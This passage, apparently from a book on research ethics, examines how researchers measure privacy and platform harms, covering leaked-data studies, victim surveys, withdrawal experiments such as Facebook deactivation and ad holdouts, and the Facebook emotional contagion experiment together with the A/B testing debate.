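Researchers who study a leak may intrude on its victims again, even if they did not cause it. The risk depends largely on which records they need. Kesari used the FTC's published state totals, which identify nobody. Studying behaviour on a dating site requires records of individual users, and if the site is for affairs, merely having an account is sensitive. The company's own logs at least come from someone who already held them, although users did not join the site to take part in research. Using files that thieves have posted online is much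 harder to justify.

The usual defence of studying stolen files is that they are already public, so one more reader makes no difference. Few of the Vastaamo patients would agree that a sociologist may read their therapy notes because an extortionist already has. On Calo's account, a reader whom the victims never notice may do them no privacy harm but could still wrong them, as a hacker does by secretly watching someone's screen.

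Using stolen files also carries practical risks. Every download creates another copy that can leak, and a researcher who links the files to other records may learn things the thieves did not know. A paper that says where to find the files may send new readers to them, and buying them rewards the thieves.

Asking the victims for permission would show them more respect, but some might first learn of the breach from the researcher's email. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo found that people can worry more about such an email than about the research itself.

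Researchers often don't need to read what leaked. A study of whether the Vastaamo leak led to more suicides would need to establish who the patients were and which of them later died by suicide, but not what they had told their therapists. An official body that already holds health records could compare the patients with similar people who had therapy elsewhere, and give the researchers only the totals. Researchers who want to open the stolen notes should have to explain why a method like this cannot answer their question.

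### What people say has happened to them

Company logs and crime statistics can't show what an intrusion felt like, so researchers also ask people directly. In *The Slow Violence of Surveillance Capitalism*, Wu, Bice and colleagues (2023) asked 1,275 American adults on Prolific whether they had recently felt violated by ads based on their online activity. They invited the 420 who said yes to describe an experience, and 315 did.

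Wu and colleagues sorted these accounts into four kinds of harm: psychological distress, loss of autonomy, changes in how people use technology, and ads that single people out for a personal trait or vulnerability. One participant looked up headstones for a grandmother and afterwards saw several ads a day that reminded them of the death. Another, who had not come out as transgender at work, saw a large ad for a trans pride flag just before a meeting and no longer opens their phone around colleagues. A third stopped booking therapy appointments online after seeing ads about depression and post-traumatic stress.

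An experimenter might not have thought to look for any of this. A study that randomly showed people targeted ads and then measured their mood would miss the person who now books therapy by phone. Accounts like these help experimenters decide what to measure.

Victims' reports cannot show how much harm targeted ads cause. Wu and colleagues recruited only people who already felt violated by such ads, and asked them for an incident that had affected them personally, so the sample leaves out people who liked the ads or were indifferent to them. About a third of the people screened qualified, but this does not show how often the ads upset them or how badly. A quarter of those who qualified chose not to describe their experience, perhaps because it was too trivial or too painful.

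The accounts also have no control group. Someone who has just lost a grandmother would be grieving anyway, and cannot know how much easier the grief would have been without the ads.

People can also be wrong about the cause. Several participants thought their phones were listening to them. Wu and colleagues call this a debunked myth, but argue that the fear is harmful whether or not the belief is true. That is reasonable, but a regulator who responded to these reports by banning eavesdropping would leave people with the same ads and the same fear.

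Wu and colleagues suggest that courts could treat the time and money people spend on avoiding ads as evidence of injury. One participant, for example, had removed every Amazon Alexa device from the house. This would give courts a number, but it would depend on people's fears as well as on what companies do.

Victims can't report an intrusion they don't know about. Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020), in *What breach?*, studied the web browsing of 303 people and found that only 16 per cent had visited a page about any of six major security incidents. Some of the others may have heard the news elsewhere. But a person who has never heard of a breach can suffer fraud because of it without knowing the cause.

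### Rating harms that have not happened

In *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan asked 400 students about harms they expected rather than ones they had suffered. The students considered an AI system that infers personal data and uses it either to predict who will drop out of a course or to choose job candidates. For each of six kinds of data, including personality traits and disabilities, they rated their agreement with statements about 14 possible harms, such as bias, manipulation and stress, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

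The students expected nearly all of the harms if the system used demographic details, emotional states or disabilities. They thought using data on motivation or creativity would be harmful in predicting dropouts but not in hiring. Most did not consider motivation or creativity inherently private, so a law that protected only private data could miss harms that people expect.

Gajavalli and colleagues randomly assigned each student to the education or the hiring version, so the context probably caused the difference in ratings. But the ratings were the students' opinions, and no AI system had judged any of the students for the study. Agreement that a practice "can" lead to biased decisions also doesn't measure how often it does or how much it harms the people affected.

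The answers to the 14 statements rose and fell together. In the education version, Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of consistency with a maximum of 1, was at least 0.93. From this, Gajavalli and colleagues conclude that the statements all measure one thing, privacy harm, and that adding up the answers would give the total. But students who distrusted AI would also have agreed with most of the statements, so the total may partly measure distrust. It also gives every harm the same weight, so a student who strongly expects stress and mildly expects harassment gets the same score as one who expects the reverse.

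People's own accounts can help measure the size of a harm if researchers ask the same questions of people who were not exposed. After a clinic leaks its records, for example, researchers could survey its patients and those of a similar clinic that had no leak, asking both groups about sleep, anxiety and fraud before mentioning the breach. Facebook could make the same comparison between users who see ads and those it randomly keeps free of them.

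## Taking an exposure away instead of adding one

Facebook can make that comparison because almost everyone on the site already sees ads, so removing them for a few users exposes nobody to anything new. A withdrawal experiment randomly removes an exposure that people already live with. The people who keep the exposure are the control group, because the removal is the treatment.

The fraud study would have caused about 38 frauds. If the company already sells everyone's data and agrees to stop for 3,800 people, the study would instead prevent about 38 frauds, by the same arithmetic, provided that the fraud ends when the sale does.

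Withdrawal may also become the only practical experiment. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, point out that it will get harder to study AI by introducing people to it as fewer people are left who don't use it. A study of new users can't show what AI does to people who have relied on it for years.

### Does the study wrong its control group?

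A withdrawal experiment may leave some people better off and, by Feinberg's test, leaves the control group no worse off than they would have been. These features make it seem ethically easier than adding an exposure, but researchers can wrong people without causing the original harm. The doctors at Tuskegee didn't give anyone syphilis, but they wronged the men by misleading them about their care and keeping them from treatment, even after penicillin had become the standard cure. People left in an exposure have a similar complaint if the researchers know it is harmful, could end it, and choose to watch instead.

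Most withdrawal experiments are different. When economists paid a random group of Americans to leave Facebook in 2018, they did not know how leaving would affect people, they could not pay everyone, and the control group was free to quit at any time. When a possible benefit can't be given to everyone, random selection is a fair way to decide who gets it. Offering the control group the same payment afterwards would have been fairer still, but it would have cost more and ended any long-term comparison.

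A company that studies its own practice is in a different position from an outside researcher, because it created the exposure, profits from it and can end it for everybody. If Facebook's ads harm people, Facebook wrongs the users who see them, whether or not it runs an experiment. But once an experiment clearly shows the harm, Facebook can no longer say that it didn't know, and if it keeps showing the ads, it is choosing to go on harming people. An outside researcher with the same result can't switch off the ads, but does owe the control group a warning.

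Whether a study takes an exposure away or imposes one also depends on what would have happened without the study. Suppose a company has decided to stop tracking its users' locations, and its analysts ask to keep tracking a random 5 per cent to measure the effect of stopping. Without the study, the company would have stopped tracking these users too. The analysts are therefore imposing an exposure on them and need the same justification as anyone else who does that, even though the study resembles a withdrawal experiment in which 95 per cent of users get relief.

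Participants can also lose something when a study takes an exposure away. Few users would object to missing some ads, but one person who gave up Facebook in 2018 "felt very cut off from people that I like". Researchers still have to ask people before taking away something they value.

### Facebook without ads

A holdout group is a random set of users from whom a company withholds a feature that everyone else receives. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) studies the one at Facebook. Since 2013, Facebook has withheld ads from about 0.5 per cent of users in the newsfeed, the stream of posts people see when they open the app. It assigns users to the group by a calculation on their account number, keeps them there for as long as they use the site, and does not tell them. The researchers say these users have never seen an ad in the newsfeed,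 which makes the holdout closer to preventing an exposure than to ending one.

In spring 2022 the researchers surveyed 53,083 users in 13 countries, some with ads and some without, to find out how much they valued Facebook. They measured willingness to accept, which here means the least money users would take to go a month without Facebook. People may name any figure when nothing depends on it, so the researchers offered each user a random amount between $5 and $100. Some of those who accepted would later get the offer for real, and those who refused would get nothing. Someone who would want $40 therefore has a reason to accept $50 and refuse $20. The median willingness to accept is the offer that half of users would refuse.

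If ads make Facebook worse, people who see them should want less money to leave. The median amount was $31.95 a month for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them, a difference of −$0.90 (95 per cent confidence interval −$3.06 to $1.25). The data are therefore compatible with ads lowering the median value of Facebook by up to about $3 a month, raising it by up to about $1, or having no effect.

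This excludes a large effect on the typical user. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they can reject a median loss of more than 10 per cent of Facebook's value. But a loss of $2 a month is well inside the interval, and would total $2.4 billion a year for every hundred million users who lost that much. The smallest difference that the study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was $3.18 a month, which was also Facebook's average monthly revenue per user worldwide in early 2022. The study might well miss a loss from ads to the typical user that was nearly as large as the company's revenue from an average one.

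A median also reflects little of the harm to a badly affected minority. If ads were harmless to most people but very upsetting to one user in twenty, the median would barely move. Privacy harms may be concentrated in this way, since the FTC economist Daniel Wood estimates that the quarter of people who value their privacy most account for at least half of privacy's total value.

The result doesn't measure privacy harm, mainly because the experiment changed only the ads. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the amount or kind of data that Facebook used. Facebook observed users in both groups, so any harm from being observed cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's valuation from the other's.

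The payment people would want for leaving Facebook is also an indirect measure of how its ads affect them. The person in the study by Wu and colleagues who kept seeing ads about a grandmother's death might still need Facebook to keep in touch with family, and so ask for the same payment as before. Someone who loses money to a fraudulent advertiser may blame the advertiser rather than Facebook. And ads that help people find things they want could offset ads that distress them, resulting in a difference of zero even though some people were harmed.

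Users who see ads spend 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook, which is one sign that ads change the experience. They might be annoyed or clicking through to shops, but the study doesn't show which.

Nils Wernerfelt, one of the researchers, suggested in Kellogg Insight's *Everyone hates ads on social media or do they* that "all the regulatory brouhaha about this may be misplaced". That could be right if people worry that ads are irritating, but it doesn't follow if they worry about what companies know about them. Wernerfelt worked at Meta during the research, and four of the other six authors still worked there when they wrote the paper.

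A smaller doubt is whether the two groups were still comparable when they answered. Facebook assigned users at random, but users chose whether to take the survey. The *Online Appendix for “The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads”* reports that 4.7 per cent of those without ads who saw the invitation answered the main question, compared with 3.7 per cent of those with ads. Respondents in the two groups differed slightly in age and other traits, but adjusting for the remaining differences did not change the result.

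### Four weeks without Facebook

People can demand a lot of money to give up something that makes them unhappy. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, found signs of this in a 2018 experiment, which they ran independently of Facebook, with approval from review boards at Stanford and New York University. They recruited 2,743 American Facebook users through an ad for a study of "internet browsing" and asked how much they would want to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then randomly chose some of the 61 per cent who wanted less than $102 and paid them $102 to do it.

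Leaving Facebook freed about an hour a day, some of which people spent watching television alone and some seeing friends and family. An index of wellbeing that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety rose by 0.09 standard deviations, which would move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 54th percentile. Participants also knew less about the news and held less polarised views on policy.

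An ordinary survey could have greatly overstated the effect. Before the experiment began, people who used Facebook more were also less happy, and treating that correlation as causal would have suggested an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, more than twice the experimental estimate. Part of the gap may be because lonely or depressed people spend more time on Facebook.

About 80 per cent of those who left Facebook for four weeks thought it had been good for them. Yet the median user had wanted $100 to leave, and the time away reduced the amount people wanted for another four weeks by at most 14 per cent. Allcott and colleagues don't think it is clear which measure a policymaker should prefer. People care about things besides their mood, such as knowing the news and hearing about a cousin's wedding, so a high price is not necessarily a mistake. But if leaving Facebook can improve the mood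 of people who demand $100 to do it, a study that measures only the price, like the one on ads, can miss a harm to wellbeing.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, run before the 2020 election, that found smaller effects. The researchers worked with Meta, which could not block publication and which also ran its own deactivation study, Project Mercury. They paid some users to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks and others for only the first week. The longer absence improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, but the Instagram result was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

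People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of theirs that way. The trial therefore mostly compared Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. This is a serious limitation for privacy research, because those services collect data too. Deactivation also removes messages, news, ads and social comparison, so even a large improvement in mood could not show that data collection had been the problem.

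### Two weeks without ChatGPT

In a trial that Zhao and colleagues published in November 2026, 625 American ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Most used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3 per cent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The trial concerned loneliness, which is a privacy harm only if information about the user causes it, but an experimenter could use the same design to study a privacy harm.

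Loneliness fell more in the two-week group than in the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). The difference of 0.10 standard deviations is about the size of the change in wellbeing in the 2018 Facebook trial. The p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be about twice as large or close to zero. The two-week group also reported seeing more people each day, and worked no more or less than the others. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking an AI.

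Two weeks after the trial ended, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was still there (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). The two-week group may have kept up the habit of asking other people. But they also reported using AI less than the one-day group did, so their use may not have fully returned to its earlier level. The usage records that some participants shared showed no significant difference between the groups, so it is uncertain how much the two-week group had actually cut down.

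By the end of the two weeks, 26 per cent of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, perhaps because only the two-week group had an $80 bonus at stake. If the people who left the one-day group were busy and sociable, those who remained would look lonelier and the benefit of giving up AI would look too large. Zhao and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for who dropped out, but they could adjust only for traits they had measured.

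The trial also exposed participants to monitoring. Both groups installed a browser extension that enforced the rules by blocking 36 AI services and checking participants' lists of recent ChatGPT conversations, including those held on other devices. They had agreed to take part, but a similar study of privacy harm would monitor people to learn what happens when someone else stops monitoring them.

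### Knowing that the exposure has gone

There is no placebo for giving up an app like Facebook, so participants know they have given it up and may feel better because they expected to. At the start of the 2018 trial, two-thirds of participants agreed at least somewhat that people who spent less time on Facebook would soon realise they didn't miss it.

Allcott and colleagues checked whether participants were telling the researchers what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Sixty-two per cent thought the researchers had no agenda or weren't sure. The effects were also similar among those who thought the aim was to show that Facebook is bad for people. This is good evidence that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, but it can't rule out an effect of expectation, because people who expect to feel better may really feel better.

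Asking the control group to give up the app briefly, as in the 2020 trial and the AI trial, reduces the effect of expectations a little. Everyone then knows they are in a deactivation study, although someone who quits for two weeks can still expect more from it than someone who quits for a day. In the AI trial, mood and general wellbeing did not improve significantly, which is evidence against the simple explanation that people felt better because they expected to. But many people have read that AI is isolating, so they might have expected quitting to reduce loneliness in particular.

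Facebook's holdout avoids the problem because its members don't know they are in it, but they also never agreed to be. A researcher who asks for consent can reduce the problem by telling people what they will give up but not which outcomes the study will measure.

Participants' expectations are less of a problem when a study measures the unease of being watched, because that unease depends on what people believe. If an app stopped tracking a random half of its users and told them so, some of their relief would come from the announcement, but outside an experiment people would also be relieved by an announcement they trusted.

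### Who volunteers, and what stopping can't undo

Very few people agree to leave a platform for a study. Facebook invited 10.6 million users to the 2020 trial, and 19,857 were in the main analysis. Researchers can weight the results to match the age or politics of all users, but they can't adjust for every trait that makes someone willing to leave. In 2018 they also excluded the 39 per cent who wanted $102 or more. Those people might have benefited most from Facebook, or they might have been the most hooked and had the most to gain by stopping. Within the sample, the effects were not consistently different for people who asked for more money. That is reassuring, but it provides little evidence about someone who wanted $500.

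Even among volunteers, the effect of stopping may not be the reverse of the effect of starting. Someone who has learned to avoid looking up symptoms because of tracking may keep avoiding it for years after the tracking ends. The Finnish households under surveillance had changed their routines within months, and a week without cameras might not have changed them back. A temporary break can also exaggerate the benefit of stopping permanently. Participants' answers to text messages during the 2018 trial showed no clear trend over the four weeks, but four weeks is short compared with the years many of them had spent on Facebook.

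Leaked data is the hardest case because nobody can take it back. Suppose that selling customers' data has raised their yearly fraud rate from 2 to 3 per cent. The company stops selling the data of a random group, but thieves continue to use what they already have, so the group's rate falls only to 2.8 per cent in the first year. A withdrawal experiment would find only a fifth of the harm the sale had done. By the same formula as before, the researcher would need about 110,000 people per group to detect that effect, instead of 3,800. A null result from a smaller study might mean either that the sale was harmless or that the harm was permanent.

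### One person leaving, or everyone

These trials estimate what happens when one person gives something up and nearly everyone else carries on. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) show that the answer can be very different when everyone gives it up together. They asked more than 1,000 American college students about deactivating TikTok and Instagram for four weeks, with real money at stake. TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate on their own, but would have paid $24 for all the participating students at their university, including themselves, to deactivate together. Instagram users wanted $47 to deactivate on their own and would have paid $6 for the whole group to do so.

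Many of the students who wished the platforms would disappear stayed because they were afraid of missing out. So part of the money people demand for leaving compensates them for being absent while their friends are still there. The same may be true of the roughly $31 that users wanted for a month away from Facebook, and of the $100 in the 2018 trial. It would be a mistake to read those sums as how much better off Facebook's existence makes people.

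The privacy benefit of leaving a platform can also depend on whether others leave. Someone who quits alone still appears in friends' photos and address books, so a trial of individual departures could find little benefit even if everyone leaving would bring a large one. But a ban might also send everybody to a rival that collects just as much data. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) surveyed 900 young TikTok users in January 2025, days before a US ban was due to begin. About as many said they would value Snapchat less as said they would value it more if they alone lost TikTok. If everyone lost TikTok, those who said they would value Snapchat more outnumbered those who said they would value it less by 15 percentage points.

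The same researchers also studied more than 800 undergraduates at the University of Chicago who cut down together, limiting their use of TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every 10 minutes they gave up, their use of other social apps rose by 8.6 minutes. The study had no randomly assigned control group, so some of that rise might have happened anyway. A proper test would need many universities, randomly assigned to give up the apps or keep them. Each university that gave them up would have some students who didn't want to take part but whose friends had all stopped using the apps.

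## Facebook's emotional contagion experiment and the dispute over testing on users

The people who gave up Facebook or TikTok for those studies had agreed to do so. In January 2012, Facebook experimented on several hundred thousand users without their agreement. It hid some of their friends' posts to find out whether moods spread from person to person through the site, an effect psychologists call emotional contagion.

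Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory had been Hancock's graduate student there during the experiment.

### What Facebook changed and what it measured

People's friends post more than anyone can read, so software chooses which posts appear in the news feed. From 11 to 18 January, Facebook altered this choice for 689,003 randomly selected people who used the site in English. Without any researcher reading the posts, a program classed a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word from a standard list, and as negative if it contained at least one negative word.

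The experiment had four groups of about equal size. One group saw fewer positive posts and another saw fewer negative posts. Each time someone in these two groups loaded the feed, each post of the relevant kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the user. The omitted posts stayed on the friends' own pages and could appear the next time the user loaded the feed.

The other two groups were control groups. Each experimental group needed its own, because 46.8 per cent of posts contained a positive word and only 22.4 per cent contained a negative one, so hiding a tenth of the positive posts shortens the feed more than hiding a tenth of the negative ones:

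0.10 × 46.8% = 4.68% of all posts

0.10 × 22.4% = 2.24% of all posts

Facebook therefore hid a matching share of randomly chosen posts from each control group. Any difference between an experimental group and its control group should then come from the emotional content of the missing posts, not their number.

The researchers measured the percentages of positive and negative words in the users' own status updates that week. The table shows how each experimental group differed from its control group.

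| What Facebook hid | Positive words per 10,000 written | Negative words per 10,000 written |
|---|---|---|
| Some positive posts | 10 fewer | 4 more |
| Some negative posts | 6 more | 7 fewer |

The average participant wrote about 200 words during the week. Hiding positive posts therefore cost about one positive word for every five people.

In standard deviations, Kramer and colleagues give the largest of these effects as 0.02 and the smallest, the rise in negative words, as 0.001. The smaller figure looks like a misprint. With two groups of equal size, the effect in standard deviations is about twice the test statistic, t, divided by the square root of the number of people:

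2 × 2.71 / √310,046 ≈ 0.01

That is ten times the published figure, though still tiny. There seems to be another error in the statistics for the rise in positive words when negative posts were missing. The paper gives p < 0.003, but the reported t of 2.19 implies a p-value of about 0.03, which makes this the weakest of the four results.

Users also wrote less. Those who saw fewer positive posts wrote 96.7 per cent as many words as their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 99.7 per cent as many as theirs. This matters to Facebook because it needs people to keep posting, and the paper describes the experiment partly as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging.

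### Words are not moods

Kramer and colleagues conclude that the emotions friends express on Facebook influence people's own moods, but they inferred those moods from what people wrote.

An explainer on PsyPost, a psychology news site, suggests that people might write less cheerfully when their friends seem gloomy because they don't want to stand out. They would be choosing what to post rather than catching a feeling. For example, someone who sees three friends complaining about January may put off announcing a promotion but be just as pleased about it.

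Kramer and colleagues argue that their results show more than mimicry, because people who saw fewer negative posts used more positive words as well as fewer negative ones. This rules out simple mimicry but not conformity, since a person trying to fit in with a cheerful crowd would do both. The argument also relies partly on the weakest result in the paper.

Counting words is a crude way to detect emotion. PsyPost's *Facebook emotions can be viral but aren't very contagious* notes that "love" and "nice" count as positive even when the writer is being sarcastic. This is a less serious problem than conformity, because sarcasm is presumably about as common in the control groups, so it would blur a real difference more than it would create a false one.

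The word counts also leave out people who wrote nothing. About 620,000 of the 689,003 users posted at least once that week, so Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 70,000 others whose reactions the study could not measure. If a gloomier feed made someone too unhappy to post, that person is missing from the results. Asking a random sample of users how they felt, as the later deactivation studies did, would have given much better evidence about mood.

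Even if the words reflected moods perfectly, a small average would reveal little about vulnerable users. A fall of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that all 155,000 or so people in the group became very slightly less cheerful. It could also mean that 2 per cent of them, about 3,100 people, fell by a full standard deviation while nobody else changed:

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.02

Some users may also have felt better because they saw fewer cheerful posts to envy, which would offset harm to others in the average. Any group of 155,000 adults includes thousands who are already depressed, and the paper does not report their results separately. The only selection condition it gives is that people viewed Facebook in English, so there is no sign that anyone tried to exclude teenagers or people at risk.

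### Was anyone harmed?

James Grimmelmann, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, told the Guardian that "the study harmed participants because it changed their mood", according to Research Live's *Emotion proves contagious on Facebook*. One reply is that the study is weak evidence that moods changed, and that the change in the words participants used in their posts was very small.

Facebook's outside defenders can make that reply more easily than the researchers can. The researchers wrote that small effects can have large consequences across a huge network, and that the link between emotions and physical health makes the findings important for public health. If so, making 155,000 people's feeds gloomier was also a risk to their health, though a small one for most of them.

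The people who wrote the missing posts were bystanders, and they may have had more at stake than the readers. Someone who writes that their marriage has ended may be hoping for company. If Facebook hides the post from some of their friends because it contains a sad word, fewer people will get in touch. Those friends could still find the post on the writer's page, but they would need a reason to visit it.

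### Terms of service as consent

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants had consented to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics.

The paper says that all users accept Facebook's Data Use Policy when they open an account, "constituting informed consent for this research". But the policy did not describe the study or its risks, and Facebook did not add the word "research" to it until May 2012, four months after the experiment.

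Another problem with the claim is that using people's information and experimenting on them require different kinds of permission. A data policy concerns what a company may do with information, so it might cover counting the emotional words in people's posts. It is much harder to read as permission to change what people see to test whether they become less cheerful.

Facebook always filters the news feed and constantly changes how it does so without asking users each time, so its defenders can fairly reply that there was no natural feed to tamper with. But users who accept a filter presumably expect it to serve them. Kramer and colleagues describe the purpose of the ranking as showing people what they will find "most relevant and engaging", and hiding a friend's good news because it is good news does not obviously do that.

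Facebook could have asked users months earlier whether they were willing to be in unannounced experiments, much as Prolific asks its members about deception. Asking at the time of the experiment would probably have spoiled it. Even if only one user in a hundred had agreed, Facebook had hundreds of millions of users and would have had more than enough volunteers, though they would have been less typical of its users.

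Participants also had no way to opt out except to stop using Facebook, and they had no reason to opt out because they didn't know they were in an experiment. The paper mentions no debriefing, though Facebook could have messaged every participant when the week was over. The public learned about the experiment from the news in 2014, and anyone who had used the site in English in January 2012 could wonder whether they had been in it.

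### How the study went unreviewed

Cornell's review board decided that the project did not fall under the university's programme for protecting research participants, because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes. This decision was not an approval, but Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, told The Atlantic that the researchers' letter reported approval from Cornell for a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch.

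The description of the data as pre-existing is also hard to reconcile with the paper, which lists Guillory and Hancock among those who designed the research. Segelken and Shackford (2014) announced it as a study by social scientists at Cornell, the University of California, San Francisco, and Facebook. In Cornell's and Facebook's favour, the paper credits Kramer alone with running the experiment and analysing the data, so the university researchers may never have handled anyone's records. But most of the ethical decisions in an experiment concern its design, such as whom to expose, how much, and whether to ask for their consent. If a board reviews only the handling of data, academics can avoid review by letting a company run the experiment.

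In July 2014 the journal published an editorial expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Verma (2014) explained in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the journal's policy was to follow the Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, which in most cases treats informed consent and a chance to opt out as best practice. As a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the rule, and the rule did not stop the researchers from using data that Facebook had collected. The editors had therefore thought it appropriate to publish the paper, but they were concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out.

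Retraction Watch found the notice confusing because the journal seemed to be faulting the study for not meeting a standard it had decided not to apply. Some critics wanted a retraction, according to Relias Media's *Special Report*. A retraction would have been an odd way to help readers, because nobody had shown that the results were false. But when journals refuse to publish studies done without consent, academics have a reason to insist on it.

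Refusing to publish also has a drawback. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) explains that tests a company runs only for its own use generally do not count as research under the Common Rule, because the company does not intend to contribute to general knowledge. Critics heard about Facebook's experiment only because the company published it, and there would have been no controversy if Facebook had set out to learn how to manipulate its users' emotions and kept the answer to itself. Other companies could conclude that they should keep quiet. Facebook later set up an internal review process for research.

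### What the three Rs would have changed

Replacing, refining and reducing, the principles Salganik adapts from animal research, would each have spared some users.

Researchers had already found a way to study emotional contagion without manipulating users' feeds. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain as a natural experiment. Rain changes the emotional tone of what people post, and they found that it also changed the posts of friends in cities where it was not raining. Kramer co-wrote the paper, which appeared three months before the news feed paper. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, observed a random sample of Twitter users for a week without altering what they saw, and used a statistical model to discount some other explanations.

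Neither method fully answers Facebook's question. A friend in a rainy city may pass on a bad mood by phone, so the study of rain cannot show how much of the effect came through the feed. On Twitter, people may follow others who are like them and react to the same news, and the model could correct for only some of these effects. Both methods also measure words, so the same doubts apply about whether words reflect mood.

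A more refined experiment could have left out the group that saw fewer positive posts. Kramer and colleagues found no significant difference in effect size between hiding positive posts and hiding negative ones, so hiding only negative posts could have shown contagion without making anyone's feed gloomier. It would still have affected friends whose posts about their troubles were hidden.

Hiding fewer posts from each user, another possible refinement, would make it harder to reduce the number of participants. If hiding half as many posts halved the effect, the study would need four times as many people to detect it.

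The formula from the fraud study shows how far Facebook could have reduced the experiment. Measured in standard deviations, the variance in each group is 1, and an effect of 0.02 requires:

n = 7.85 × (1 + 1) / 0.02² ≈ 39,000 people per group

In Facebook's experiment, about 155,000 users in each group posted something. If the researchers had used 39,000 such users per group and hidden only negative posts, they could have detected contagion by altering the emotional tone of about an eighth as many users' feeds.

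The study needed the larger sample to detect the smaller effects of about 0.01, such as the rise in negative words when positive posts were missing. Detecting these took about 157,000 people per group, almost exactly what it had. But those effects were mainly useful for ruling out mimicry, and they don't rule out conformity, so they were a poor reason to involve several times as many people. Kramer and colleagues also had data on what participants had written the week before, which they used to check that the groups were alike. Adjusting for it could have further reduced the number of people needed.

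### The A/B illusion

The ethicist Michelle Meyer became the best-known defender of experiments like Facebook's. An A/B test is a randomised comparison of two versions of a product. People tend to see risk and unequal power in such a test but not in an untested change that a powerful company imposes on everyone, a tendency Meyer calls the "A/B illusion". In a 2015 post for the Petrie-Flom Center, she argues that running a test without consent is sometimes more ethical than following one's intuition and imposing version A on everybody.

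*Please experiment on us* (Collins, 2015) quotes an opinion piece by Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris. They argue that when Facebook started, it was already experimenting on all its users, because it gave them a new way to share emotional information with unknown effects on their moods, but that nobody could learn much from this experiment because it had no control group.

For a company choosing between two versions of a news feed, the argument goes roughly like this:

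1. The company may give everyone version A, or give everyone version B, without asking.
2. Nobody knows which version is better for users.
3. In a randomised test, each user gets A or B, so nobody gets anything that the company could not have given to everyone.
4. Users have no less say in the test than they would have in a change for everyone.
5. The test can show which version is better.
6. Therefore the test is at least as ethical as giving everyone A or B on a hunch.

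This is a good argument about many tests. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) give the example of Pearson Education in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*. Pearson, which sells teaching software, randomly assigned students at different schools to see one of two sets of encouraging messages or no messages, and the press criticised it for experimenting on them. Nobody had complained about the old software, which offered no encouragement, and probably nobody would have complained if Pearson had added encouragement for everyone. In the test, students who saw no messages attempted more problems, so adding the messages without testing them might have made the product worse.

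One objection to the argument is that a test treats people as a means to knowledge, whereas a change for everyone at least aims to serve them. But companies' motives are rarely so distinct. Facebook changes its feed to keep people on the site, and an A/B test can aim to serve users too. Motive matters more when the researchers expect one version to make people feel worse and want to see if it does.

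Someone who condemns the test but accepts the same change for everyone could answer the charge of inconsistency by accepting both, as Meyer would prefer, or by deciding that Facebook should ask before making any change that might affect people's moods. Meyer and colleagues allow that it is often perfectly reasonable to insist on consent before anyone imposes an untested policy. It would be absurd to require consent for a change in the shade of a button, but many people would want to be asked before a change that exposes their private information, whether or not it is part of a test.

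### Do people object to experiments or to what is in them?

Meyer and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to test whether the illusion exists. They randomly assigned each person to read about someone who gives everyone A, gives everyone B, or runs an experiment to compare the two, and asked how appropriate the decision was on a scale from 1 to 5.

In the first study, 413 people read about a hospital director who wants doctors to follow a list of safety precautions. Printing the list on the back of doctors' badges got an average rating of 3.93, and putting it on posters got 4.35. Randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster got only 2.74. The pattern appeared in eight of the nine subjects studied, including genetic testing and self-driving cars, and among health professionals as well as the public. The exception was basic income.

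The researchers also read the explanations participants gave in four of the experiments. Of those who had read about a test, 18 per cent complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who had read about a change made for everyone had the same complaint, although nobody in those stories had asked permission either.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2020) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Critical condition*. In six studies, people rated either a change in a company's policy or an experiment to test it. When they found all the policies acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they found the experiment unacceptable too, though less so than the policy.

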